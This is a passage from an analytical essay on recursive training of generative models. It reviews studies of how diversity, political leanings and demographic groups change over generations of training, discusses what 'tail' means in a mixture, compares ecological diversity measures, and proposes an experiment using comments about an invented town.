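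In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) found a kind of deterioration that would not show up in most diversity scores. They used eight pretrained models with one to three billion parameters each. In each generation, all eight models wrote text, and each then trained from its original weights on a shared pool of 2,100 of those texts.

When each model supplied an equal share of the pool, the 20 most common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in five generations. The models often wrote chains of loosely related words late in a text. Yet at least 94% of four-word sequences in every model's output were distinct, and the ratio of different words to total words within a text rose. Dropping words that people normally repeat raises this ratio, so the rise is not evidence of more varied content.

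In other runs, Microsoft's Phi-2 supplied up to 90% of the pool. At that share, the other models changed more slowly than they did with equal shares, and after five generations they were about two and a half generations behind the equal-share runs. They did not end up closer to Phi-2's writing. The experiment can't show whether a dominant supplier would make the others disappear, because Liu and Han reset every supplier's share in each generation, as in the earlier case of a mixture with fixed weights.

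Measured convergence can depend heavily on the choice of embedding. With one text encoder, the distance between the eight models' outputs fell from 101 to 21 units, which looks like strong convergence, but with another it barely changed. A finding that the models became more alike may therefore hold for only some aspects of the text.

### Political positions over generations

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) came closer to the town's problem by tracking political leanings. They trained on tweets by US senators and varied the share of left-leaning tweets from none to all. In each of 20 generations, they took one of four pretrained models with one to two billion parameters, fine-tuned it on 4,000 tweets from an accumulating pool, and added a mixture of generated and new human tweets to the pool. They had a larger model rate the political lean of 250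 generated tweets, then sorted the tweets into eight bins.

The share of neutral tweets tended to rise, while the shares of extreme-left and extreme-right tweets tended to fall. The shares of more moderate positions on both sides stayed roughly constant. Kovač and colleagues suggest that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones.

The extremes on both sides tended to lose share and the centre to gain it. Drift alone would not explain this, because it makes individual shares rise or fall at random. Strong average leanings in either direction also weakened, while a moderate left lean grew stronger and a moderate right lean reversed. All these changes would follow if every chain moved towards the same point, somewhat left of neutral. Each generation starts from a pretrained model, which could supply that point, as the shared prior does for chains of Bayesian learners.

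Losing both ends counts as thinning if political lean is one broad distribution, but as a loss of weight if the far left and far right are separate positions. The tweets may also have expressed the same positions more mildly. Ratings of lean would then move towards neutral even though no position had lost supporters.

The sample is also too small to show that a rare position has disappeared. A position with a 1% share has an 8% chance of being absent from 250 tweets even if the model still produces it at its original rate.

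Kovač and colleagues also measured the semantic variety of all the output. On the senators' tweets, it fell only slightly relative to the first model, although the extreme positions lost share in a separate set of runs.

Their largest experiment used 800 clusters of posts and articles, with two chains for each, to examine which human data lead to bigger losses. Higher lexical diversity in the human data was associated with greater losses, and higher semantic diversity with smaller ones. When they trained on Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source rarely predicted what happened to text in the style of another. Only three of the 21 significant relationships were between different sources. A minority that writes mostly on one forum may therefore gain little protection from a large corpus collected elsewhere, although the experiment did not test minority positions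 directly.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a much more abrupt change. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, then trained ten further generations on model-generated articles alone. A classifier that scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written articles labelled the output.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 produced 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist articles, which leaves 5.3% left-leaning. After fine-tuning on balanced human articles, a third of them left-leaning, it produced 53.7% right-leaning articles. The right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6, while the centrist share stayed near 35%. These rounded figures leave almost no left-leaning articles.

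A position with about 500 articles should survive drift for hundreds of generations. Independent sampling would typically move its share by only about three percentage points in six generations. Something other than drift must be the cause, and the decoding method is a likely candidate. Wang and colleagues always used the model's most probable continuation. If one continuation has a probability of 55% and another 45%, this method selects the first every time, so a small difference in probability can eliminate the alternative in a single generation.

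*Data Feedback Loops*, a study of models whose outputs become later training data, supports this explanation in general terms. It found that how much bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. Always choosing the most probable continuation produces outputs that do not behave this way.

In every generation, Wang and colleagues prompted the model with passages from all 1,518 original articles, so every left-leaning article had a successor. The left-leaning share could fall only if some successors were no longer left-leaning. In one example, a critical article about Donald Trump and immigration gradually turned into praise of his personal qualities. The model trained on human articles had already replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants".

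The later figures are less reliable because the text deteriorated and was largely incoherent by generation 10. The classifier was trained on coherent articles, and its accuracy on those does not show how well it labels repetitive fragments. It may assign most damaged text to one side. The early change in word choice is stronger evidence, but it comes from one article.

An experiment in *LLM Web Dynamics* began with known stances but did not track how they changed. Wang and colleagues gave three chat models a store of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency: seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each of 60 steps, every model read half of the store, answered a question about Bitcoin's future in one sentence, and added its answer to the store. By the end, only a tenth of the posts were human.

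The models' answers became much more alike, and each model's own answers also clustered tightly. The final examples all predict growing adoption and then mention volatility and security concerns. This looks more like two positions merging than one replacing the other, since a single sentence now includes both the hopeful and the doubtful case. But chat models often hedge anyway. Also, none of the models was retrained, so the experiment shows how answers change when models read one another's posts rather than what recursive training does.

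### Groups of people

The clearest report of a group disappearing comes from experiments with image generators. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of generators, each on the output of the one before, and used a fixed classifier to label the demographic group in each picture. In some runs they also trained a chain of classifiers, each on labels assigned by the one before.

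When both loops ran together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished. Wyllie and colleagues found that groups could lose representation even if the starting data were unbiased, and that a higher share of synthetic data worsened the effects. A classifier's count can miss changes within a group, as the core erosion of bags showed, but a count of zero is strong evidence that the group has disappeared.

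Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy that fills each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, as far as a limited pool of candidates allows. It improved representation and reduced unfairness. However, they warn that it may select the same minority examples more often, which could speed up collapse within the group. A quota can therefore keep a view from disappearing while still allowing it to thin. In the counting model, if ten comments fill a quota of 100, the view's share rises tenfold, but its variety is still that of ten comments.

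In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 professional biographies and then on five successive rounds of generated ones. They tested whether it recognised the professions of men and women equally well.

In one version, each generated biography began with 30 tokens of human text. The gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and was 19.4 after the fifth. In the other version, the model saw three human examples before writing each biography, and the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5.

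Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness grows before general performance declines. The first round with human openings supports this, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely moved (from 42.1% to 42.0%). But in later rounds the score fell to 32.1% with human openings and to 24.6% with examples, which is about what guessing would give. The smaller gap at the end of the version with examples may therefore mean that the model had become worse for everyone.

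Perplexity improved throughout, but it was calculated on each round's own training data. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human text, so this improvement is little evidence of how well the model predicts real biographies.

A growing gap is consistent with thinning. If the generated biographies of women in a profession became more alike, the model might stop recognising women with less typical careers. But the gap measures how a model treats groups, not the variety or number of their biographies. Each round also contained equal numbers from all 28 professions, so no profession could lose share.

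### Narrowing in a single generation

Some variety is lost before any model trains on another model's output. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the first model trained only on human stories, yet its share of distinct three-word sequences was 44.2%, compared with 70.6% for people. This first drop accounts for more than four fifths of the total fall by the sixth model.

Proskurina and colleagues found that biographies generated at low temperatures had a less varied vocabulary than human ones. Given the same opening words, the model's continuations also usually stayed closer to the opening than human ones did. At a temperature of 0.9, the vocabulary was about as varied as in human text. Liu and Han cite Wu and colleagues' finding that a model's output is already less diverse than its training data, an effect known as generative monoculture. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hamilton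 in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote narratives from a narrower range of perspectives than older OpenAI models did.

Similarly, if a researcher asked a model to answer a questionnaire as 1,000 different opponents of closure, the answers might vary less than those of real opponents, even if their average was right. This would be thinning at the source, because the request fixes the number of opponents and only the variety of their answers can fall. It would not show that opponents lose share when the model writes freely.

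A loss of variety after one generation does not show how fast variety will fall over several. If every generation kept the same fraction of variety as the first, small losses would compound. But part of the first loss may come from the model's fixed habits or limited capacity, which would not necessarily reduce variety further in later generations.

The figures from Guo and colleagues allow a rough check. The first column below shows the fraction of distinct three-word sequences kept in the first step, and the second shows the average fraction kept in each later step.

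| Task | Kept in the first step | Kept per later step | Sixth model if every step matched the first | Sixth model observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 84% | 94% | 29% | 49% |
| Scientific abstracts | 64% | 91% | 5% | 30% |
| Stories | 63% | 97% | 4% | 39% |

Projecting the first step forward would have greatly exaggerated the lexical loss in all three tasks. It would have worked well for the syntax of stories, where the first step kept 87% of the variety and each later step kept 86% on average. So even within one experiment, a single generation predicts later losses for one kind of variety and not another. A study of survey answers or factual claims from one model likewise can't reliably predict later losses, however carefully it measures the initial gap.

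### An experiment that could measure both losses

None of these experiments measures both the variety within each position and the position's survival in the same chain. Kovač and colleagues come closest. They report the share of output in each of eight ranges of political lean, but give a diversity score only for the whole output. Calculating that score within each range would be a useful first step, but testing the counting model requires more control over the starting data.

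A researcher could write 100 questions about proposals in an invented town and collect 200 short comments on each. Because the proposals and the local facts behind the arguments would be invented, it would be harder for the pretrained model to restore a missing view from its pretraining data.

On half of the questions, ten of the 200 comments would take the minority position, and on the other half only four would. Several arguments would support each minority position. The researcher would match each minority position with one majority argument on the same question that has the same number of comments, divided among the same number of wordings. The two would differ only in whether the comments make up a whole position or one part of a larger one.

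Under exact counting, about nine of the 50 larger minorities and 25 of the 50 smaller ones would disappear within ten generations on average, as would the same number of matched arguments. If the matched majority arguments survived more often, the network would be passing information between arguments on the same side. A small position would then be at greater risk than a common position's rare argument, even if their counts were equal.

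The prompts should contain only the question, because an opening taken from a human comment could reveal the comment's position and bring that position back in every generation. The main chain should use a temperature of 1 and no truncation, since other settings would mix their own effects with drift. Further chains could add a lower temperature, a filter or a fixed share of fresh comments. Running each version twice, once from the original pretrained weights in each generation and once from the previous generation's weights, would show how much of what was lost the pretrained model restores.

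To measure the result, the researcher would draw a second, larger sample from every model and keep it out of the training data. In a sample of 1,000 comments per question, a position with a 5% share would have about 50 comments, enough to estimate the variety of its arguments. She would need to compare the same number of comments from each generation, because a smaller sample contains fewer arguments even if the model has lost none.

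For each position, she would report its share of all comments, its effective number of arguments (calculated from the entropy within the position) and its core coverage. Core coverage is the share of all comments that make one of the central arguments she listed before training, relative to the original share. Together, the three figures distinguish the types of loss.

| Share of the position | Effective number of arguments | Core coverage | Loss |
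|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Steady or rises | Thinning |
| Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Disappearance |
| Steady | Steady or rises | Falls | Core erosion |
| Falls on both sides, as compromises nobody proposed increase | Varies | Falls on both sides | Merging |

Labelling errors would matter most for the smallest positions. If a classifier wrongly assigns 1% of majority comments to the minority, a minority that has disappeared will still appear to make up about 1% of comments. A position that began at 5% would then seem to have kept a fifth of its original share. People would therefore need to check every comment that the classifier assigns to a position that has nearly disappeared.

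The researcher would also need several independent chains, because all the questions in one chain share a network and their results may be correlated. The computing time should be manageable. Guo and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours for six rounds with 273,000 long stories. If GPU time grows in proportion to the amount of text, ten chains of ten generations with 20,000 comments of 50 tokens each would take a little over 100 GPU hours on the same model, plus the time to generate and label the larger samples.

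## Whether a minority position is a small component, and what each loss means

Warnings about recursive training and minorities tend to rest on a short argument:

Premise 1: Recursive training removes the tails of a distribution.

Premise 2: Minority positions lie in the tails.

Conclusion: Recursive training removes minority positions.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) makes this kind of argument about language, and identifies rare words, less-resourced languages and culturally significant variation as most at risk. The conclusion follows only if both premises use "tail" in the same sense. Each premise is true in some sense of the word, but "tail" has at least three senses when applied to a mixture.

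### Weight, density and distance

A group is in the tail by weight if it produces a small share of all samples. An item is in the tail by density if the model gives little probability to it and to items like it. An item is in the tail by distance if it lies far from the mean of the whole distribution.

For a single bell curve, the three senses of "tail" apply to the same points, because points far from the mean have a low density and together make up a small share. In a mixture, they can apply to different points, and then different procedures remove different tails. Sampling error removes whatever has a low count, truncation and low temperatures remove whatever has a low density, and a filter that keeps the comments closest to the average removes whatever is far from it. Premise 1 can therefore be true in any of the three senses, depending on the procedure, and premise 2 has to use the same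 one.

Suppose 95% of comments favour closing the centre, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% oppose it by repeating a slogan in nearly identical words, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The height of a view's peak is proportional to p/σ, which is 0.95 for supporters and 1.25 for opponents. The opponents are in the tail by weight, but their slogan is the densest point in the distribution. If the researcher discards the least probable 5% of comments, the opponents lose under 4% of theirs, and their share of the remaining comments rises slightly. When the two views varied equally, the same cut removed almost three quarters of the opposing comments.

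With only one feature, the opponents' standard deviation has to be less than a nineteenth of the supporters' for their peak to be higher. But the peak of a Gaussian with d features is proportional to p/σᵈ, so the required difference shrinks as features are added. With ten features, a standard deviation about a quarter smaller in each is enough, and with 100 features, 3% smaller. Comments differ in many ways at once, so their density may depend more on how uniform a view is than on how many people hold it.

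A popular view can also consist entirely of improbable items. Suppose the supporters divide their 95% evenly among 475 phrasings, so each makes up 0.2% of comments, while the opponents still have one slogan at 5%. Every majority comment is then further into the density tail than any minority comment. In samples of 1,000, each supporting phrasing appears twice and the slogan appears 50 times. After ten generations of exact counting under the replace regime, about 71% of the supporting phrasings have disappeared on average, and the slogan is almost certainly still there.

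Distance from the mean is also an unreliable sign that a view is small, because a small view can lie at the mean. Suppose opinions fall on a line, with supporters of closure centered at −3, opponents at 3 and people who want to charge cars at 0. The two large views have 47.5% each, the charging view has 5%, and each view has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0, so a filter that keeps the tenth of comments closest to it would raise the charging view's share from 5% to about 43%.

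A density filter would do the opposite. The charging view is too small to form its own peak at this distance, so it only partly fills the gap between the two large views, and the density is lowest at its centre. If the researcher discards the least probable 5% of comments, she removes about 41% of those in favour of charging, starting with the most typical. The large views lose only about 3% of their comments. A compromise position could therefore undergo core erosion with one common filter and grow with another.

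The argument is strongest if "tail" means low weight. Premise 2 then means that minority positions make up a small share of the training text, not that few people hold them. A fifth of the town might write 1% of the comments, while ten residents write a third of them. Premise 1 becomes a claim about counts, and items with equal counts are nearly equally likely to be lost, whatever they are. The repaired argument is sound for exact counting in the replace regime, but its conclusion is weaker than the original: recursive training removes positions that contribute few comments to each sample, and it removes a majority's rarer arguments just as readily.

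### The claim about marginalised communities

In an appendix to their work on selection, Qiao and colleagues report a stronger claim, that low-resource languages and marginalised communities often occupy underrepresented regions of the data and so may suffer collapse earlier and more severely than others. They take it from a position paper, *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, in which Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) use "low-resource" broadly, to include communities that lack the money or computing power to collect data and train models. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues also stress that a community may dominate one data set and be marginal in another.

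Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexities than English and French, so the researchers place them nearer the tail. After they added generated sentences, the perplexities of all the languages fell and their distributions began to overlap. The researchers present the result as preliminary.

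The figure is weak evidence for the claim. Perplexity measures the density of text under one model, in this case a GPT-2 that learned mostly from English. It does not measure a language's share of the web, let alone a viewpoint's share within a language. According to the caption, the researchers added 5,000 generated samples for every language, so no language's weight could fall. Lower perplexity and more overlap would fit a loss of variety within each language, but they would also fit generated text being easy for a model to predict. Because the GPT-2 was pretrained, the perplexities describe a change in the pool of text, not in a model trained on that pool.

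The order of the losses doesn't fit the argument well either. If languages at the tail are affected first, Indonesian and Albanian should have moved furthest, but according to the caption, Swedish and Polish did. The sample sizes also differ between the caption and the main text, with 15,000 real and 5,000 generated sentences in one and 16,000 and 2,000 in the other.

Later in the same paper, Jarvis and colleagues make a better argument, which does not depend on tails. They suggest that writing real text takes resources, while generating text will soon take almost none. The amount of generated text in a language might then rise with the number of its speakers, and the amount of real text with their wealth. A poorer community would have less text in total and a larger synthetic share within it.

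This would matter because a view's protection comes from its number of fresh examples. If two communities each contribute ten texts to every training set, one with 30% fresh texts would keep far more of its variance than one with 5%. The premise about costs is a forecast, though, and the paper also describes a better case in which every community has a similar synthetic share and high-resource languages might even suffer more at first.

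Proskurina and colleagues found that unfairness rose before general performance declined, and that the rise was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output. They did not compare when small and large communities lose their variety, and the groups they studied were men and women, who do not differ mainly in their share of the text.

The claim is plausible for communities with little text, especially those with little new human text. For minority opinions, it rests on an analogy with languages. The analogy is imperfect because a model can usually distinguish Albanian from English easily, whereas two sides of a local dispute share nearly all their words.

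### One person's phrasing is another's view

Suppose some people support closing the centre to cars so that children can walk to school, and others support it because they want cleaner air. These are two phrasings of one view about closure. Then the council asks whether electric cars should be exempt. Those who care about clean air may say yes, and those who worry about children may say no. The two phrasings are now opposing positions, although the comments are the same and only the analyst's question has changed.

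A realistic mixture is therefore nested. Positions contain arguments, and arguments contain wordings. Thinning at one level can be disappearance at the level below.

If a position's supporters have eight equally common arguments with four equally common wordings each, they have 32 effective phrasings. If one argument vanishes with all its wordings, 28 remain. The number also falls to 28 if all eight arguments survive but each thins to an effective 3.5 wordings. An analyst who treats each position as a component would call both changes thinning and measure the same amount. An analyst who treats each argument as a component would call the first change a disappearance and the second thinning.

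The distinction is therefore relative but not arbitrary, because once a question fixes what counts as a position, each loss has a definite meaning. The analyst can also report several levels, similar to how Zhang and colleagues count points in a smaller ellipse inside the core. But if she finds that no minority view disappeared at one level, she can't assume that the same holds for the levels below.

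### Measuring variety without boundaries

Ecologists have met this difficulty for decades, because biologists keep revising which organisms belong to separate species. One response is to replace the boundary with degrees of similarity. In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed quadratic entropy, the average dissimilarity between two randomly drawn individuals. If Δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between types i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals

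Σ pᵢ Δᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where the sum covers all pairs of types.

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, built a family of measures that includes a version of Rao's. Let Zᵢⱼ = 1 − Δᵢⱼ be the similarity between two types. The "ordinariness" of type i is its average similarity to a random individual, (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpⱼ. The diversity of order q is then

D = (Σ pᵢ · (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)),

with limiting formulas for q = 1 and for infinite q. The result is an effective number, so 18 equally common types with nothing in common score exactly 18. At q = 2, it is one divided by the average similarity of two random individuals. If different types have no similarity at all, q = 1 gives the effective number from the first section, which came from entropy.

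One example in the paper can easily be adapted to the town. If 10% of comments oppose closure, 30% want a charge and 60% favour closure, and the analyst treats the three views as completely dissimilar, the diversity of order 2 is 2.2. If she then splits the supporters into two equal camps, one for safety and one for clean air, and again assumes no similarity, the score rises to 3.6 although no comment has changed. If she gives the two camps a similarity of 0.9, the score rises only to 2.3, so it no longer depends heavily on how she divides the comments.

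She doesn't need to draw one. For q = 2, she can sample pairs of comments, rate each pair's similarity and average the ratings. Leinster and Cobbold recommend this kind of estimate for microbes, where species are hard to define. They use genetic similarity to compare the gut bacteria of two people.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning. It takes a matrix of similarities between a model's outputs and computes the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. It doesn't need labels or reference data, but the user has to supply the similarity function.

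This is a good reply to the complaint that every diversity score depends on arbitrary categories. But the analyst still has to make three choices, and any of them can hide the loss of a minority position.

An analyst of opinions first has to decide what makes two comments similar. "Close the centre now" and "Don't close the centre now" share most of their words but take opposite positions. Suppose the comments within each side are identical, and opponents make up 10%. If the two sides have no similarity, losing the opponents lowers the diversity of order 2 from 1.22 to 1. If a text encoder gives the two sides a similarity of 0.9, diversity falls only from 1.02 to 1, a drop that is easy to miss. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective in this way and see the flexibility as an advantage. They point out that two strains of a malaria parasite may look almost identical across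 the whole genome but differ in the small part that determines the immune response. Similarly, the analyst has to compare comments by the part that determines their position.

The researcher then has to choose q; a higher q gives rare types less weight. If a view with a 1% share disappears and leaves one other view, diversity falls by 50% at q = 0, by 5% at q = 1 and by 2% at q = 2. The original Vendi Score weights items in proportion to how common they are, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other values of q for this reason.

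The choice of q can determine whether diversity appears to rise or fall. Between 1996 and 2005, a reef in the western Caribbean lost three species of coral while the surviving species became more evenly common. Leinster and Cobbold calculate that its diversity fell for q below about 0.3 and rose for nearly every higher value. An analyst who relied on entropy would have reported an increase in diversity. Leinster and Cobbold advise plotting diversity for all values of q, which would show that the result depends on q.

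The remaining choice is scale. A common way to turn a distance d into a similarity is Z = e^(−ud), where the analyst picks u. Suppose two arguments for the same position are a distance of 1 apart and two positions are 4 apart. With u = 0.1, the arguments have a similarity of 0.90 and the positions 0.67, so even different positions count as much alike. With u = 2, the similarities fall to 0.14 and 0.0003, and the two arguments count as nearly separate views. Choosing u therefore means deciding again how finely to divide views. Leinster and Cobbold suggest plotting the results for a range of u as well.

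Like total entropy, these scores can't tell the analyst which loss has occurred, whatever the setting. If opponents and supporters have nothing in common, Leinster and Cobbold's formula for combining separate groups gives a diversity of order 2 of

1 / (w₁²/d₁ + w₂²/d₂),

where each w is a side's share and each d is its own diversity. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and eight arguments on each side, the total is 9.8. It falls to 9.0 if the opponents thin to a single slogan. It also falls to 9.0 if they keep all eight arguments and their share drops to 5.8%. Similarity makes the total less dependent on categories, but an analyst who wants to know whether opponents have disappeared must still say who the opponents are.

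### Asking for a view by name

People use a generative model in two ways, and each reveals a different loss. A council officer might ask it for typical comments on the closure without naming a side, while a student preparing for a debate might ask for comments against the closure.

The officer's output contains each view in proportion to its weight. For the student, the weight cancels. The probability of comment x, given that it comes from view k, is

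pₖfₖ(x) / pₖ = fₖ(x),

as long as pₖ is above zero and the model understands the request. A view with a weight of one in 10,000 can therefore give the student as wide a range of arguments as a view with a weight of one half. Weight matters most for what the model writes unprompted, and spread matters most for what it writes on request.

A low weight is also fairly easy to correct. If the researcher can identify a view that makes up 1% of her comments, she can count each of its comments eleven times, which raises its share to 10% without changing the variety within the view.

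That is also why the same remedy does little for a thinned view. Suppose the opponents' eight arguments were once equally common, and now 95% of their comments say that the shops will lose trade. Ten requested comments would originally have covered about six of the arguments on average. Now there is a 60% chance that all ten make only the argument about trade. The student gets a stereotype of the opposition. If the researcher raises the opponents' weight tenfold, the officer gets that stereotype ten times as often.

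Reweighting can still help within a view. If the seven other arguments in the opposing view survive at low frequency, the researcher can give more weight to the comments that make them. But she has to know which arguments to look for, and she can't restore any that have disappeared.

Once a view has disappeared, no one can request its distribution, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Only data from outside the loop, such as an archive of old comments or a new survey, can bring back what its holders wrote.

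| State of the view | Unprompted output | Requested output | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight, full spread | Seldom includes the view | Varied | Raising its weight |
| Full weight, thinned | Includes it in proportion, in few forms | A stereotype | Raising its surviving rare arguments; outside data for lost ones |
| Core eroded | Includes it in proportion, in atypical forms | Marginal or mislabelled examples | Raising typical examples, if any survive |
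| Disappeared | Never includes the view | Nothing, or an imitation | Outside data |

The imitation in the last row is a practical problem because a neural network asked for a lost position will usually write something anyway. It may draw on its pretraining, the position's name, or what opponents have written about it. Jarvis and colleagues cite Farnadi and colleagues, who report that language models invent more facts about minority groups and produce seemingly arbitrary text on related topics. Those findings don't come from recursive training, but they suggest that a fluent answer is weak evidence that a position has survived, so the researcher still needs her original list of arguments.

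Once a view is rare in unprompted output, people may also ask for it less often, even though the model could still answer such requests well. For example, a resident who has never read that the town could charge cars for entry is unlikely to ask for arguments in favour of it.

Requests can keep a view's weight up. Jarvis and colleagues note that users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so its languages are unlikely to collapse the way they would if the model chose the language itself. If people keep asking for opposing comments and the answers enter the next training set, the opponents are in nearly the same position as a view with a fixed weight, which can't disappear but can thin, and measuring their share would not detect the thinning.

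Jarvis and colleagues suggest that small communities might generate synthetic text in their own languages just to keep their share of the training data, which they describe as communities being pushed to poison their own data. That description is too strong if the community also adds enough new human text. Without that text, the community has increased its share by adding copies of a view that may already be thin.

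### What goes with the phrasings

Losing a phrasing sometimes affects only style. If half the opponents write "bad for shops" and half write "bad for shopkeepers", little is lost when either wording disappears. The loss is greater when the wordings express different reasons.

Suppose the opponents began with arguments about trade, disabled access and longer bus journeys, and only the argument about trade survives. The council then closes the centre for a month, and the shops' takings hold up. Anyone who relies on the model's comments would conclude that the case against closure had failed. The view kept its full weight but lost the arguments about access and bus journeys, which the trial didn't test. A thinned position is easier to refute because its defenders seem to have only one argument.

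An argument may also come mainly from one group of people. If wheelchair users write most of the comments about access, for example, losing that argument removes nearly all wheelchair users from the town's comments. The opponents' share would not reveal this, particularly if other opponents' comments replaced the missing ones. The change would look like thinning on the question of closure, even though a group of residents had disappeared from the comments.

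The same holds for ways of speaking. Jarvis and colleagues recall that the builders of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, discarded every document containing any of about 400 offensive words. This removed many slurs, but it also removed writing in which the targets of those slurs had reclaimed them. Filters in a recursive loop could repeat this mistake every generation. The kind of narrow-reference filter that Qiao and colleagues studied may misclassify a dialect as bad grammar.

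Some languages can lose more word forms than others at the same weight. Turkish, Korean and Swahili build words by joining many small parts, so they have very many rare forms. If a model treats each form as a separate item, each appears fewer times on average in a given amount of text, and drift should remove more of them. How a tokenizer divides the words could change this considerably, because the parts recur far more often than the whole words. Jarvis and colleagues list both the structure of these languages and the choice of tokenizer as open questions.

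*Losing our Tail, Again* claims that languages would lose more than obsolete or decorative elements. It says people shaped language through a balance of convergence and divergence, while models pull it towards whatever is likely. The paper argues from existing research and does not measure how much meaning disappears with each phrase, which would be hard to do.

Jarvis and colleagues also set out the opposing view that recursive training might strip out errors, since there are many ways to be wrong and no single one should dominate the data. Similarly, an artificial language often becomes more regular and easier to learn when people pass it along a chain of learners. The counting model gives this view some support, because a false claim that each writer garbles differently has a count of 1 in every version, while an accurate claim that many people repeat has a high count. But the model removes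 items because their counts are low. If wheelchair users each describe a different obstacle, their comments have the same low counts as the garbled claims and disappear at the same rate.
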